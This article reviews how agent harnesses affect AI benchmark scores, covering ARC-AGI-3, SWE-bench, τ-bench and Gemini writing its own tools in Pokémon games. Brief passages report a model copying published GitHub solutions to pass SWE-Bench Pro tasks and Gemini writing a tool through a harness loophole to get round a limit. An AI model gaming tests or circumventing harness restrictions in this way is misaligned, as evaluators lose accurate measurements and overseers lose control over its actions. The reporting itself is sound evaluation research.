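Training on similar games may have raised both of Astra's scores, 62.7% and 99.9%. It is a poor explanation for the gap between them, because the model's weights were the same in both harnesses. The gap mainly shows how much lower Astra scores when it can't build on its earlier work.

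The difference between Opus 5's two scores is less clear. The log and the code tools are general, but the prompt may contain advice about the games, and the builders could study all 25 public games in advance. Running the same harness on the semi-private games would show how much of the 99.95% carries over, and running Opus 5 on the public games in the Standard harness would provide the proper baseline.

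### Results since September

Several models have since reached Astra's level. ARC Prize's *Results* lists these scores, among others, up to 20 November 2026.

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| 21 September | Grok 4.7 | 10.05% |
| 28 September | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 72.44% |
| 29 September | GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.37% |
| 7 October | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2.82% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.46% |
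| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% |

The list gives one score per model and does not name the harness. GPT-6's 99.95% must be the Provider Adapter result, while GPT-5.6's 7.78% is the Standard one, so a reader who compares scores down the column will make the same mistake as the September news reports. Without knowing the harness, we also can't tell how much of the increase from Opus 5's 30.16% to Sonnet 5.5's 72.44% two months later comes from the model.

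If the scores above 96% all come from provider adapters, the test can no longer distinguish between the best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic when it is run with those adapters. The Standard harness may still be able to, since Astra earned less than two-thirds of the points there.

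## Coding and customer-service benchmarks under different harnesses

Researchers have also compared harnesses on the same models in programming and customer service. In one comparison from 2025, changing the harness moved a model's score by 48 percentage points. In another, from October 2026, the harness accounted for 0.3% of the variation in results. These findings look contradictory partly because the two figures measure different things.

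Most of the evidence comes from SWE-bench and its successors, in which an agent receives a bug report from a real software project and has to change the code so that hidden tests pass. In τ-bench, the agent works for an airline or a shop, talks to a simulated customer and changes records in a database.

### Splitting up the variation

Variance is the average squared distance of a set of numbers from their mean. Variance decomposition divides the total variance among its sources. Suppose two models attempt five tasks in each of two harnesses.

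| Invented results | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, harness X | solved | solved | solved | solved | failed | 80% |
| Model A, harness Y | solved | solved | failed | failed | solved | 60% |
| Model B, harness X | solved | solved | solved | solved | failed | 80% |
| Model B, harness Y | solved | failed | failed | failed | failed | 20% |

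Model A averages 70% and model B 50%, so the model effect is 20 points. Harness X averages 80% and harness Y 40%, so the harness effect is 40 points. Moving from X to Y lowers A's score by 20 points and B's by 60. This difference is the interaction between model and harness, and without it both scores would fall by 40 points. A leaderboard that used only harness X would show a tie, because both models score 80% under it.

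The mean of the four scores is 60%. The model averages lie 10 points from it and the harness averages 20 points. Each score is also 10 points away from what those two effects alone would predict. Squaring these distances gives

variance of the scores = 100 (model) + 400 (harness) + 100 (interaction) = 600

The harness therefore accounts for two-thirds of the variance in the scores. We can also split up the variance of the 20 individual results, counting a solved task as 100 and a failed one as 0. This variance is 2,400, so the same harness effect is only 17% of it, and the model and the interaction are about 4% each. Differences in task difficulty account for 27%. The remaining 48% covers luck and cases like task 5, which A solved only in harness Y.

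### The 48-point swing

The largest difference between harnesses appears in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), which reports 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks. On some benchmarks, it compares a harness built for that kind of work with a generalist harness, which uses the same tools and prompts everywhere. For SWE-bench Verified Mini, a set of 50 tasks, the specialised harness was SWE-Agent, which gives the model a custom interface for editing code. SWE-Agent beat the generalist harness in 11 of 12 comparisons.

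OpenAI's o4-mini had the largest drop in score. At low reasoning effort, it solved 54% of tasks (27) with SWE-Agent and 6% (3) with the generalist harness, according to HAL's results page *o4-mini Low (April 2025)*. At high effort, it scored 50% and 2%, according to *o4-mini High (April 2025)*. The date in both titles is the model's release date. Zhang, Xu and colleagues cite o4-mini's drop in arguing that harnesses should be disclosed, and they also list drops of 34 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

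With 50 tasks, chance could easily move such a difference by 15 points, but not by 48. The cause is less certain. Kapoor and colleagues searched the logs of three other benchmarks and found that agents had met an obstacle, such as a crashing browser or a missing code library, in roughly 40% of failed tasks, but they did not publish the same analysis for SWE-bench Verified Mini. On other benchmarks, the generalist harness lowered scores much less. On ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis tasks, o4-mini at low effort scored 20% with it and 27% with the specialised harness. The 48-point difference therefore probably reflects a poor fit between this generalist harness and software repair, and would be a bad estimate of how much harness choice usually affects scores.

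HAL also found that the better harness depended on the model. On Online Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 tasks on websites, Claude models did better with the Browser-Use harness and OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct, so using either harness for every model would favour one company.

### SWE-bench Verified

Zhang, Xu and colleagues cite differences between harnesses of up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 points for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model, on the full set of 500 tasks. These figures come from *Why benchmarking is hard*, which Florian Brand and a co-author, JSD, published with the research institute Epoch AI in December 2025. The maximum difference depends heavily on how poorly the weakest harness performs.

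*From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a June 2026 survey, collects scores for the same models in their developers' own harnesses and in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness that leaves most decisions to the model.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Developer's harness | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 63.7% | 10.9 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.9% | 72.7% | 7.8 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 76.2% | 2.0 points |

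The gap is smaller for the stronger models, which may need less help from a harness. Three models from two companies are weak evidence for a trend, and the developers reported their own scores. But by September 2026, scores with the minimal harness left little room for improvement. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists Claude Opus 5 at 97.0%, DeepSeek V4 Pro at 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 96.2%, all using mini-SWE-agent.

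### The small effect in SWE-Bench Pro V2

The 0.3% figure comes from Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, a repaired version of a harder benchmark from Scale AI and Reflection AI. They ran three open models on all 642 tasks in three general coding harnesses, once per combination. Mini-SWE-agent provides a single command-line tool and stops any command after 30 seconds. Pi and OpenCode add tools for reading, searching and editing files and have no such limit.

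| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% | 96.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% | 97.1% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% | 88.5% |
| Average | 94.3% | 92.2% | 95.2% | 93.9% |

Dan and colleagues split the variance in individual results by source. The task accounts for 31.7%, the model for 2.65%, the harness for 0.29% and the interaction for 0.36%. The other 65% is variation between runs that none of these explains.

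These percentages look tiny because results scored only as solved or failed vary so much. The model's share corresponds to a gap of 8.5 points between the averages of Kimi K3 and Inkling, and the harness's share to a gap of 3 points between OpenCode and Pi. Inkling accounts for most of both. Without Inkling, the two remaining models average within a point of each other, and so do the three harnesses.

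Inkling scored 7.5 points higher in OpenCode than in Pi, a gap far too large to be chance. It solved 66 tasks only in OpenCode and 18 only in Pi. So a weaker model's score can depend a good deal on the harness, even among similar ones. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved nearly every task, which limits how much any harness could change their scores. On the 51 hardest tasks, where scores could vary more, GLM-5.3 still solved 43 or 44 in every harness, while Kimi K3 solved between 41 and 45.

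Kimi K3's token use varied more than its score, with 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent. GLM-5.3 used between 3.5 and 3.7 million in all three harnesses. The differences were more extreme for o4-mini at low effort on SciCode, a set of 65 scientific programming tasks. HAL's page lists three harnesses that solved 6, 4 and 3 tasks and cost $1.74, $165.90 and $46.30 respectively.

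Dan and colleagues also had to repair some of the task environments before Pi and OpenCode would install. Without that work, the failed installations would have counted against the harnesses and increased the measured harness effect.

### Harnesses change which tasks an agent solves

Changing the harness can change which tasks an agent solves without changing its average score. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, looked for this in about 30,000 HAL runs. They found no sign that overall performance varied more or less between harnesses than between models. Their statistical model gave an 84% probability that success on particular tasks varied more between harnesses than between models, which is suggestive but well short of conclusive.

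Their main interest is whether a leaderboard would rank the models in the same order if someone repeated it with other tasks and harnesses. They measure this with a reliability coefficient between 0 and 1:

R = σ²(M) / [ σ²(M) + σ²(MT)/t + σ²(MH)/h + σ²(E)/(th) ]

Here σ²(M) is the variance due to lasting differences between models, and t and h are the numbers of tasks and harnesses. σ²(MT) and σ²(MH) measure how much models differ in which tasks and which harnesses suit them, and σ²(E) is the remaining variation. The formula omits the overall harness effect because a harness that helps every model equally doesn't change the ranking.

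Adding tasks shrinks every term that contains t, the number of tasks, but it doesn't change σ²(MH)/h, the term for how well particular models fit particular harnesses. On Online Mind2Web, reliability is 0.148, and an infinite number of similar tasks would raise it only to 0.153. Across all nine benchmarks, unlimited tasks would raise reliability by at most about 0.10. HAL's rankings of complete agents are much more reliable, between 0.935 and 0.994, because they count a model's fit with its harness as part of what the leaderboard measures.

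Hardy and colleagues also estimate how closely two harnesses would agree when ranking the same models. The estimates range from 0.151 on Online Mind2Web to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce published research. The uncertainty is large because HAL has only two or three harnesses per benchmark. The 95% interval for Online Mind2Web is 0.004 to 0.577.

### Fifteen tasks on τ-bench

In September 2026, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues ran three models in the four harnesses that come with τ-bench (*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*). The table shows how many of the same 15 shop tasks each combination of model and harness solved.

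| Harness | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-calling | 11 | 10 | 10 |
| Few-shot | 11 | 8 | 9 |
| Act | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| ReAct | 8 | 7 | 6 |

GPT-4o's score falls from 0.667 to 0.400, a difference of four tasks, when it moves from tool-calling to ReAct, a harness that prompts the model to write its reasoning before each action. When the team reran the first combination of model and harness unchanged, Sonnet solved 13 tasks instead of 11, so chance alone moved its score by 0.133. None of the three models shows a statistically significant difference between its best and worst harness.

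ReAct came last with every model, which makes a real disadvantage more plausible than its result with any one model would. The other three harnesses succeeded in 31, 28 and 29 of 45 attempts each, which is no clear difference. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues calculate that the harness explains 2.9% of the variance and the model 0.8%. They rightly treat these as rough estimates, because a few lucky runs could change the order.

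### Test examples inside a harness

τ-bench's few-shot harness puts worked examples in the prompt. While searching HAL's logs, Kapoor and colleagues discovered that the official version included examples from the benchmark itself. They had already finished the runs, and excluded this harness from their analysis. The file they identified belongs to the airline tasks, so the shop results above may be unaffected.

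This is task knowledge in its most direct form. Unlike the advice in Gemini's boulder strategist, these examples came from the test itself.

The leak's effect on scores is hard to measure. On the 50 airline tasks, o4-mini at high effort scored 60% with the few-shot harness, 56% with the tool-calling harness and 18% with the generalist harness. The few-shot harness led tool-calling by only two tasks. Most of its lead over the generalist harness must come from something other than the leak, since tool-calling had nearly the same lead without worked examples. A harness can evidently contain test material and gain little from it, but its score still can't support a claim about unseen tasks.

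### Why the estimates differ so much

An experiment by Zhang, Xu and colleagues seems to contradict SWE-Bench Pro V2. They tested GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 in three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, running each combination of model and harness twice. On average, the variance between harnesses was 7.8 times the variance between models.

Much of the contrast with 0.3% comes from the choice of scale. The three harnesses in this experiment average 53.2%, 58.0% and 63.2%. That effect is about 0.7% when measured as a share of the variance in individual results, as Dan and colleagues do, which is fairly close to 0.3%. The model effects differ much more, at about 0.02% in this experiment and 2.65% in SWE-Bench Pro V2.

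The two studies differ because the ratio of harness variance to model variance depends on which models are compared. Zhang, Xu and colleagues deliberately picked three models with similar scores on a coding leaderboard, while Dan and colleagues included Inkling, which was clearly weaker than the other two. The order of models changed in six of nine comparisons between harnesses, but some of the gaps were as small as half a point, so chance may have caused several of these reversals.

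The harnesses also differed more. The weakest had no retries, no checking of results and no compaction, while the strongest had all three and could also return to an earlier state. Pi, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent are working products that developers have already refined. Removing basic functions from a harness, or using one that fits the task badly, will have a larger effect than switching between good ones.

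A harness can also do so much of the work that the choice of model hardly affects the score. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues showed this with their benchmark, ComtradeBench, in which agents collect trade records from an unreliable data service. In the original harness, fixed code retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the results. On one task, seven models produced identical, correct submissions. When the models had to do these jobs themselves, four still had perfect scores, GPT-4o scored 0.4, and GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.

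Network access is an easily overlooked setting with a large effect on scores. In the earlier version of SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Anthropic's Claude Code, a gap that Zhang, Xu and colleagues cite as a harness effect. Dan and colleagues later found that a leading model had copied published solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When the researchers blocked the site, only 237 of those successes held up, a loss of almost 16 points on the full benchmark. Nobody has shown that such copying explains the Claude Code result, but two harnesses with different internet access would not test the model under the same conditions.

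### Disclosure or several harnesses

Zhang, Xu and colleagues propose that every benchmark score come with a **Harness Card** that describes the computing environment, step limits, tools and agent permissions, as well as how the harness manages context, when it retries, what it logs and how it checks results. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of coding agents' source code, gives a good reason for this much detail by pointing out that scores combine the effects of a harness's design with those of incidental settings such as cost limits and the default model.

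A card takes little effort to write and would help others repeat a result. But it only shows where two harnesses differ, not which difference mattered. It could also leave the τ-bench leak hidden while being accurate, since the harness did use worked examples. Finding the leak required comparing the examples themselves with the test set. The card would be more informative if it also named who wrote the harness and which test tasks they had seen.

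Zhang, Xu and colleagues recommend two methods for comparing models, and the cheaper one is to use the same disclosed harness for all of them. SWE-bench's default view of the Verified set does this with mini-SWE-agent. But different models might do better under another harness, as on Online Mind2Web, and scores from a fixed harness don't reflect improvements to harnesses, including those that models make automatically.

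The other method, testing every combination, needs at least two models and two harnesses. It can reveal interactions between model and harness that can't be seen with a single harness. ARC Prize takes a step toward this by publishing both a Standard and a Provider Adapter score. But two harnesses are too few to estimate how much scores vary across harnesses in general. The choice of harnesses can also determine the result. For example, including a broken harness could make the harness effect look enormous. Zhang, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the field has no agreed way to choose a representative set.

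Cost is the main practical objection. Kapoor and colleagues ran most combinations only once, and skipped Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web because they expected it to cost about $20,000. Hardy and colleagues suggest running fewer tasks to save money. They project that about 14 tasks on each of HAL's nine benchmarks would give a moderately reliable overall ranking for $8,144, instead of more than $47,000 for the full set. Evaluators could spend some of the savings on additional harnesses. But the projection applies to a ranking across many kinds of work, and 14 tasks would be far too few to compare two harnesses on one benchmark, as the repeated τ-bench cell shows.

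A company that is only choosing a coding agent can just test the complete product on its own tasks. But a developer who says a new model is better at programming should show that the improvement holds in more than one competent harness.

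## Models that build their own harness while playing

In April 2025, a reader commenting on *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* suggested giving a model the game, an emulator and a programming environment, and having it write its own harness. Bradshaw thought this was probably more achievable than playing the game as a human does, but doubted that the models of the time could do it. On the livestreams they didn't seem to understand their own flaws, though nobody had prompted them to look for any. The reader replied that the experiment was still worth setting up, to see when models would start to succeed, and by August Joel Zhang was running something close to it.

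In 2023, Guanzhi Wang and colleagues built a forerunner, Voyager, in which GPT-4 played Minecraft by writing short programs. Voyager saved working programs in a skill library and could reuse them in later tasks, with no change to the model's weights.

### Gemini's own tools in Yellow Legacy and Crystal

*Continual Harness* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Zhang changed the harness after Gemini finished Pokémon Blue. Gemini next played Yellow Legacy, a fan-made revision of Pokémon Yellow, on hard mode, and Pokémon Crystal. For these games, Zhang removed the hand-written pathfinder and boulder strategist and gave Gemini meta-tools for defining sub-agents, running code, editing its notes and creating new tools. Gemini won the final battles of Yellow Legacy in August 2025 and finished Crystal in November.

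In these games, Gemini built pathfinders, battle strategists and reusable scripts without being told to, whereas in Blue, Zhang had decided that route planning needed a specialist. When a puzzle in Crystal required setting several switches correctly, Gemini wrote out a truth table in its notes. It also devised a multi-stage battle plan, named "Operation Zombie Phoenix", for the last opponent.

Gemini also wrote a tool, press_sequence, to get around one of the harness's limits. The harness did not let the model send the long series of button presses needed to type a name, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Google AI Agent Achieves Pokémon Victory with “Operation Zombie Phoenix”*, a secondhand summary of the Crystal run. The tool could send them through what Karten and colleagues call a loophole in the feature that lets tools press buttons. A description of the harness at the start of such a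 run can therefore be out of date by the end.

Gemini kept revising what it had built, mostly a few navigation and battle components. The researchers recovered 14 structurally different versions of the battle strategist's prompt from the final phase of Yellow Legacy, which consists of four hard battles and then a champion. Gemini wrote these versions between turns 138,119 and 160,511, four of them within 12 turns of each other. The prompt grew and shrank several times, and near the end Gemini split it into a main battle agent and five named checks. In Crystal, the researchers recovered 10 versions of a battle adviser from about 6,000 turns.

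It is hard to tell how much these revisions helped. Gemini fought each of the first four opponents 18 to 20 times and beat the champion on the fourth attempt. Gemini may have needed fewer attempts because it had learned, because its Pokémon had grown stronger from fighting, or both. Nobody replayed the later battles with an early version of the prompt.

Gemini had taken over the specialists, but people on Zhang's side still revised the harness's system prompt and built-in tools by hand while watching the stream, and repaired recurring failures between runs.

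### The tool that never ran

On 29 August 2025, while playing Yellow Legacy, Gemini tried to use the move Fly to travel to the Power Plant, although Fly cannot go there. It kept overshooting its target in a menu, so it deleted an older menu tool, wrote a new one called fly_menu_navigator and added a note to itself to trust the new tool's output.

To run a tool that presses buttons, Gemini had to put the word "tool" in its list of buttons to press. It put "Down" there instead, so the harness ignored the tool call and pressed Down. Gemini acted as though the tool had run and recommended "Down", and sent exactly the same request 842 times. The loop lasted 1,003 turns, or about three and a half hours. It ended when Gemini detected that the cursor was back at Lavender Town, where it had started, and concluded that the Power Plant was not on the list. The menu has only about a dozen destinations,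 so the cursor had probably cycled through them many times by then.

During the loop, Gemini regularly completed a self-assessment it called mandatory. It wrote that it was "mindful of confirmation bias" and then called the same tool again. This supports Bradshaw's doubt about whether models understood their own flaws, since a reminder to look for errors did not help Gemini find this one. Karten and colleagues also observed that Gemini created most of its tools within 50 to 200 turns of meeting a new obstacle. After about 500 turns without progress, it stopped making tools and repeated what it was already doing.

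### Gemini 3 Pro and 2.5 Pro in Crystal

Zhang raced Gemini 3 Pro against 2.5 Pro in Crystal, using the same harness for both. Gemini 3 Pro reached comparable early milestones in roughly half the turns and with about 60% fewer tokens. The models differed most at a lighthouse with pits in the floor. Both got stuck there, but 3 Pro ran out of safer ideas and stepped into a pit, which turned out to be the way through. Gemini 2.5 Pro held on to its wrong assumptions, and Karten and colleagues report that it took 16,403 turns to obtain the Fog Badge.

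Quantum Zeitgeist reports that 3 Pro completed the game in 17 days with 1.88 billion tokens, while 2.5 Pro earned only four badges. It also repeats an estimate that 2.5 Pro would have needed 69 days and more than 15 billion tokens to finish, about eight times as many tokens. This projected gap is much larger than the difference over the early milestones that both models reached. Each model played only once, so a single long stall has a large effect on the estimate.

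The two models also shared a harness in a weaker sense than the Gemini models compared in Blue. Both started with the same meta-tools, but each then wrote its own sub-agents and scripts, so by the middle of the game they were playing in different harnesses. The race therefore measured each model's skill at playing and at building tools together. It avoided the main problem of April 2025, because no engineer had built better specialists for one model than for the other.

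### How Continual Harness works

Continual Harness automates the revisions that people had been making between and during Zhang's runs. Karten and colleagues describe the editable part of the harness at step t as

Hₜ = (p, G, K, M)

where p is the system prompt, G the set of sub-agents, K the skills and M the memory. A skill is a reusable routine, which can be a piece of code or a written rule of thumb. At the start, p is a generic prompt, and there are no sub-agents or memories and no skills beyond basic functions such as pressing buttons.

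The agent plays as usual and can edit these parts itself with meta-tools. At regular intervals after a warm-up period, the harness calls a second instance of the same model, the **refiner**. The refiner reads the most recent stretch of play and looks for navigation loops, failed tool calls, stalled objectives and missed chances to explore. It then makes four editing passes:

1. It rewrites the system prompt to address the failures it found.
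2. It creates sub-agents for jobs that keep recurring, corrects those that failed and deletes those that were of no use.
3. It turns successful sequences of actions into skills and repairs code that produced errors.
4. It adds missing facts to the memory, updates old ones and lowers the importance of areas the agent has left.

If Δ stands for all these edits, the new harness is Hₜ₊₁ = Hₜ ⊕ Δ, and the agent uses it from the next step on without restarting the game. Many earlier methods for improving prompts play a whole episode, revise the prompt and begin again, so they can't easily work on a problem that appears only after many hours. Continual Harness can, but a bad edit affects the rest of the same run.

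### Results on Pokémon Emerald

The researchers tested three models of the Gemini 3 family on the first 31 milestones of Pokémon Emerald, which end with the third gym. Each run lasted up to 24 hours, and each condition had at least three runs (seeds). Continual Harness either started from scratch or inherited the skills, sub-agents and memory of an earlier successful run. An inherited harness was either frozen or open to further edits.

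The minimal harness gave the model screenshots, a text map, buttons and a generic prompt. The table shows the median share of milestones reached and the median spending on model calls.

| Model | Minimal harness | Continual Harness from scratch | Continual Harness with an inherited start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | 98% for $215 | 100% for $130 | 96–100% for $110–140 |
| Flash | 77% for $30 | Varied widely between runs | 80% for $42 when still open to edits; varied widely when frozen |
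| Flash-Lite | 20% for $11 | 3–13% at similar or higher cost | 3–13% at similar or higher cost |

One milestone is worth 3.2 points, so Pro's completion differed by less than one milestone. Continual Harness made Pro about 40% cheaper without taking it noticeably further. Part of that saving may come from making fewer calls rather than from self-improvement, because the minimal harness sent one button press per step while the others could send several in one call. Testing a minimal harness that accepts a list of buttons would show how much of the $85 saving came from fewer calls.

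Flash gained about one milestone at best and cost more. Flash-Lite fell from about six milestones to between one and four. Karten and colleagues conclude that the method can't get started below a certain level of ability. This is plausible, because a model that writes poor notes and faulty tools then has to play with them. There were too few runs and milestones to determine that level.

### Better routes and the remaining gap

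The improvement is clearest in route planning. Karten and colleagues compared routes from the agents' navigation skills with optimal routes calculated by Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard shortest-path method. In from-scratch runs with Pro, the gap between the two started at nearly 50%, soon dropped below 10%, and stayed there. This measurement covers only the best tenth of the navigation skills, so it shows what the refinement could achieve rather than the quality of a typical skill.

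Most of the navigation skills were wrappers around breadth-first search and A*, both standard search algorithms, so Gemini had written much the same kind of tool that Hershey wrote for Claude in 2025. The researchers credit the skill library with most of the advantage over the minimal harness. They base this on route lengths and how often the agent used each skill, but a run with the skills removed would be stronger evidence.

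The agent left much of the rest of the harness unused. It never called most of the skills it wrote, and in from-scratch runs it saved many memories but seldom looked at them again.

The expert harness was still more efficient. It included a pathfinder, a chart of which types of Pokémon beat which, a damage calculator and a list of objectives. Writing B for the number of button presses needed to reach a milestone, the share of the gap that Continual Harness closed is

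(B_minimal − B_continual) / (B_minimal − B_expert)

and Karten and colleagues say this is more than half in both Emerald and Pokémon Red. If the minimal harness needed 8,000 presses and the expert harness 4,000, for example, Continual Harness would need fewer than 6,000. The remaining gap was largest inside gyms with a lot of dialogue and in battles that required planning over several turns.

A Princeton senior thesis on the same benchmark, *Agent Scaffolding and Self-Adaptive Methods for Embodied, Long-Horizon Speedrunning in Pokémon Emerald* (2026), reports better results for a similar method, AutoEvolve, whose harnesses were at least as efficient as the expert harness for about the first 80% of the benchmark. Both studies used Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the disagreement probably comes from a difference in the method, the expert harness or the stretch of game measured.

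### Starting with an inherited harness

A harness that contains useful knowledge should help a new run that starts with it. In the thesis, an inherited harness sped up early progress by as much as 20%, but a frozen one did worse as the game became harder, perhaps because skills written for early routes don't suit later ones.

Karten and colleagues report conflicting results for Pokémon Red. In the main text, they write that inheriting a harness and continuing to edit it was more efficient at every milestone than starting from scratch. In the appendix, they write that these runs fell behind the from-scratch runs and then behind the minimal harness. They also report there that the agents nearly stopped using sub-agents and that only about 6% of their few calls went to inherited ones. The new sub-agents had not been through the same repairs as the inherited ones. Until the researchers resolve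 the conflict, the Red result is weak evidence on whether inheriting a harness helps.

Even a clear gain from the inherited harness would not show improvement on held-out tasks. The harness came from the same game, so it could contain building locations and puzzle solutions that would apply again in the next run. An agent that starts with such a harness has much the same advantage as one whose engineer has already watched it play.

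### What "from scratch" left in place

Karten and colleagues say Continual Harness starts with no hand-crafted tools and "no domain scaffolding". This is true of the sub-agents and game strategy, but people still supplied a lot else.

The text map is the clearest case of task-specific help, because somebody wrote code to interpret this game's memory. The harness read the map from the emulator's memory. It marked walls, walkable squares, people, ledges and objects the player could interact with, both on the screen and in a small margin beyond it. Karten and colleagues argue that a person could read this information from the screen and that the map makes up for weak spatial reasoning. However, the margin isn't visible on the screen, and correct labels greatly help a model that might otherwise mistake a plant for a staircase, as the models in the thin harness of 2025 did.

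The meta-tools and the refinement procedure are more general, since an agent doing office work could also use sub-agents, skills and notes. But a person decided that the harness should have these four parts and listed the failures the refiner should look for. Karten and colleagues say that recurring failures in Zhang's runs, such as untested assumptions and tool calls with missing parameters, motivated the automation. Failed tool calls are also on the refiner's list, so its instructions still contain some of what people learned from watching Gemini play, in a fairly abstract form.

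Gemini probably knew a lot about Emerald from training, as Fable 5 did about FireRed, so a useful note about the next town may come from play or from a memorised walkthrough.

With the minimal harness, which has no sub-agents, stored memory or prepared skills, Pro reached 98% of the milestones and even Flash-Lite reached 20%. These results change how we should read the PokéAgent Challenge, which used a shorter set of milestones. Karten's group found there that models make almost no progress without aids designed for the game, and *Continual Harness* repeats this claim in its introduction.

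The two findings may be compatible if the text map counts as such an aid. The models and time limits also differed, and the new minimal harness could use the history of play so far. We can't tell which of these differences mattered most without changing them one at a time. We also can't safely say that current models in general make "almost no progress without a harness," because their progress depends on what the bare condition still provides.

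In a separate experiment, the researchers changed the model's weights as well as its harness. They trained Gemma 4, an open model family from Google, while it played Pokémon Red. After every 256 steps, Gemini 3.1 Pro supplied better responses for the weak stretches of play, and the researchers trained Gemma on those responses before it continued from the same point. The trained models made progress, while the untrained model never got past its starting milestone. These runs were not zero-shot in the wider sense, because the model was trained on the game it was tested on.

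### Continual Harness on ARC-AGI-3

Games with unknown rules are a better test of whether the method carries over. In a follow-up also called *Continual Harness*, Feng, Karten and colleagues (2026) ran the method once on each of ARC-AGI-3's 25 public games, using Gemini 3.1 Pro. They mainly compared it with Hermes, a general agent that also has memory and skills and was given the same model and access to the games. The table also includes two results they cite from the community leaderboard.

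| Agent | Model | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continual Harness | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20.54% | $774 |
| A-Evolve | Not stated | 12.30% | $5,300 |
| Hermes | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.25% | $5,674 |
| OpenClaw | Claude Opus 4.7 | 5.20% | $2,912 |

Hermes completed more levels than Continual Harness, 70 compared with 64, but scored lower because ARC-AGI-3 heavily penalises extra actions. On the levels it finished, Continual Harness used an average of 1.48 times as many actions as the human baseline, and a level finished at that ratio earns about 46%. Hermes averaged 15.30 times as many, a ratio that earns about 0.4%.

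Different stopping rules exaggerate the contrast in actions and cost. Continual Harness had to stop once it exceeded five times the human baseline on a level, so its average could not exceed five times the baseline. Hermes could continue for up to 10,000 actions, so it had more chances to finish levels slowly and at greater cost. The rules don't explain Hermes's lower score, because playing past the fivefold limit can only add points.

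Feng and colleagues attribute the efficiency to saved skills, which produced 62% of Continual Harness's actions. Hermes also wrote useful programs, including solvers and code for reading the grid, but rarely saved them. Of its 18,717 tool calls, 86% executed code and only 0.07%, or about 13, saved a skill or a memory. This fits their explanation, though the harnesses also differ in their prompts and the refiner.

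The researchers made three changes to the method for these games. The harness rebuilt the prompt only after a move in the game, it called the refiner after each completed level or lost game, and each memory had a confidence rating from 1 to 5. The rating would be useful for almost any task, but calling the refiner at the end of a level suits games with levels. None of the changes contains a solution or a hint about a particular game.

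The procedure therefore carried over from Pokémon with modest changes, but the agent started each game without the skills and notes that the procedure had produced in Pokémon. A run on the semi-private games would be stronger evidence.

### Solvers that nobody asked for

Fox and colleagues give the model much less structure in PRO-LONG. Their harness provides the complete log of play, ordinary coding tools and a short prompt, with no refiner or separate store of skills. The prompt doesn't ask for a model of the game, but the language models often wrote one anyway. In m0r0, a game where the player moves two blocks through a maze at once, GPT-5.5 wrote functions that predicted the result of each move and searched for routes of more than 50 actions. It scored 100% in all five runs, compared with an average of 34.2% for the same agent without the log.

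In another game, Claude Fable 5 wrote a simulator and replayed its recorded moves through it. It then compared the predicted boards with the real ones and corrected a rule it had got wrong. Gemini needed a check like this in the Fly menu, where it never compared what its tool was supposed to do with what the harness actually did.

Telling a model to build such tools seems to add little. Rodionov's agent, which Fox and colleagues call WorldModeler, has a prompt of about 600 lines that tells the model to write and maintain a simulator. With GPT-5.5 it scored 45.1%, compared with PRO-LONG's 41.2%, but used 5.8 times as many tokens. The 4-point lead comes from a single playthrough of each game and is only slightly larger than the uncertainty in PRO-LONG's average.

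Fox and colleagues also tested whether the model needs to keep the files it writes. Deleting them after every call lowered PRO-LONG's score only from 41.2% to 40.7%, which is within the margin of error. Without the log, the same deletion lowered the score from 24.0% to 19.9%. These results can be reconciled with Feng and colleagues' emphasis on saved skills. A model with a complete record can work out a rule again and rewrite the code, though this may cost more than keeping the files, while a model with a poorer record depends more on what it has saved.

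GPT-6 Astra went further in the same harness. For tu93, a maze with guards and moving patrols, ARC Prize reports that Astra wrote one program for navigation, then one for combat and one to model the patrols. A fourth checked its predictions against what happened. In longer runs, Astra produced small libraries of code for a single game. These programs contain as much task knowledge as any specialist program an engineer could write, but Astra acquired that knowledge while playing.

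ARC Prize doesn't give a score for Astra in PRO-LONG, so we don't know how much the programs helped. Astra hardly needed them to finish the games, since it scored 99.9% on the semi-private set when it could keep its reasoning. ARC Prize also cautions that results in PRO-LONG measure the model and its tools together.

Tufa Labs won the first ARC-AGI-3 milestone prize with its agent The Duck, which uses the small open model Qwen 3.6 27B. According to ARC Prize's account of the prize, the team reported that hand-crafted tools hurt its model and that letting the model improvise worked better. The team credited its gains to using images and to better base models. In Machine Learning Street Talk's *The Benchmark With No Instructions* (2026), a team member explains that the agent writes Python programs that can form a simplified model of the game, which it then searches with standard algorithms.

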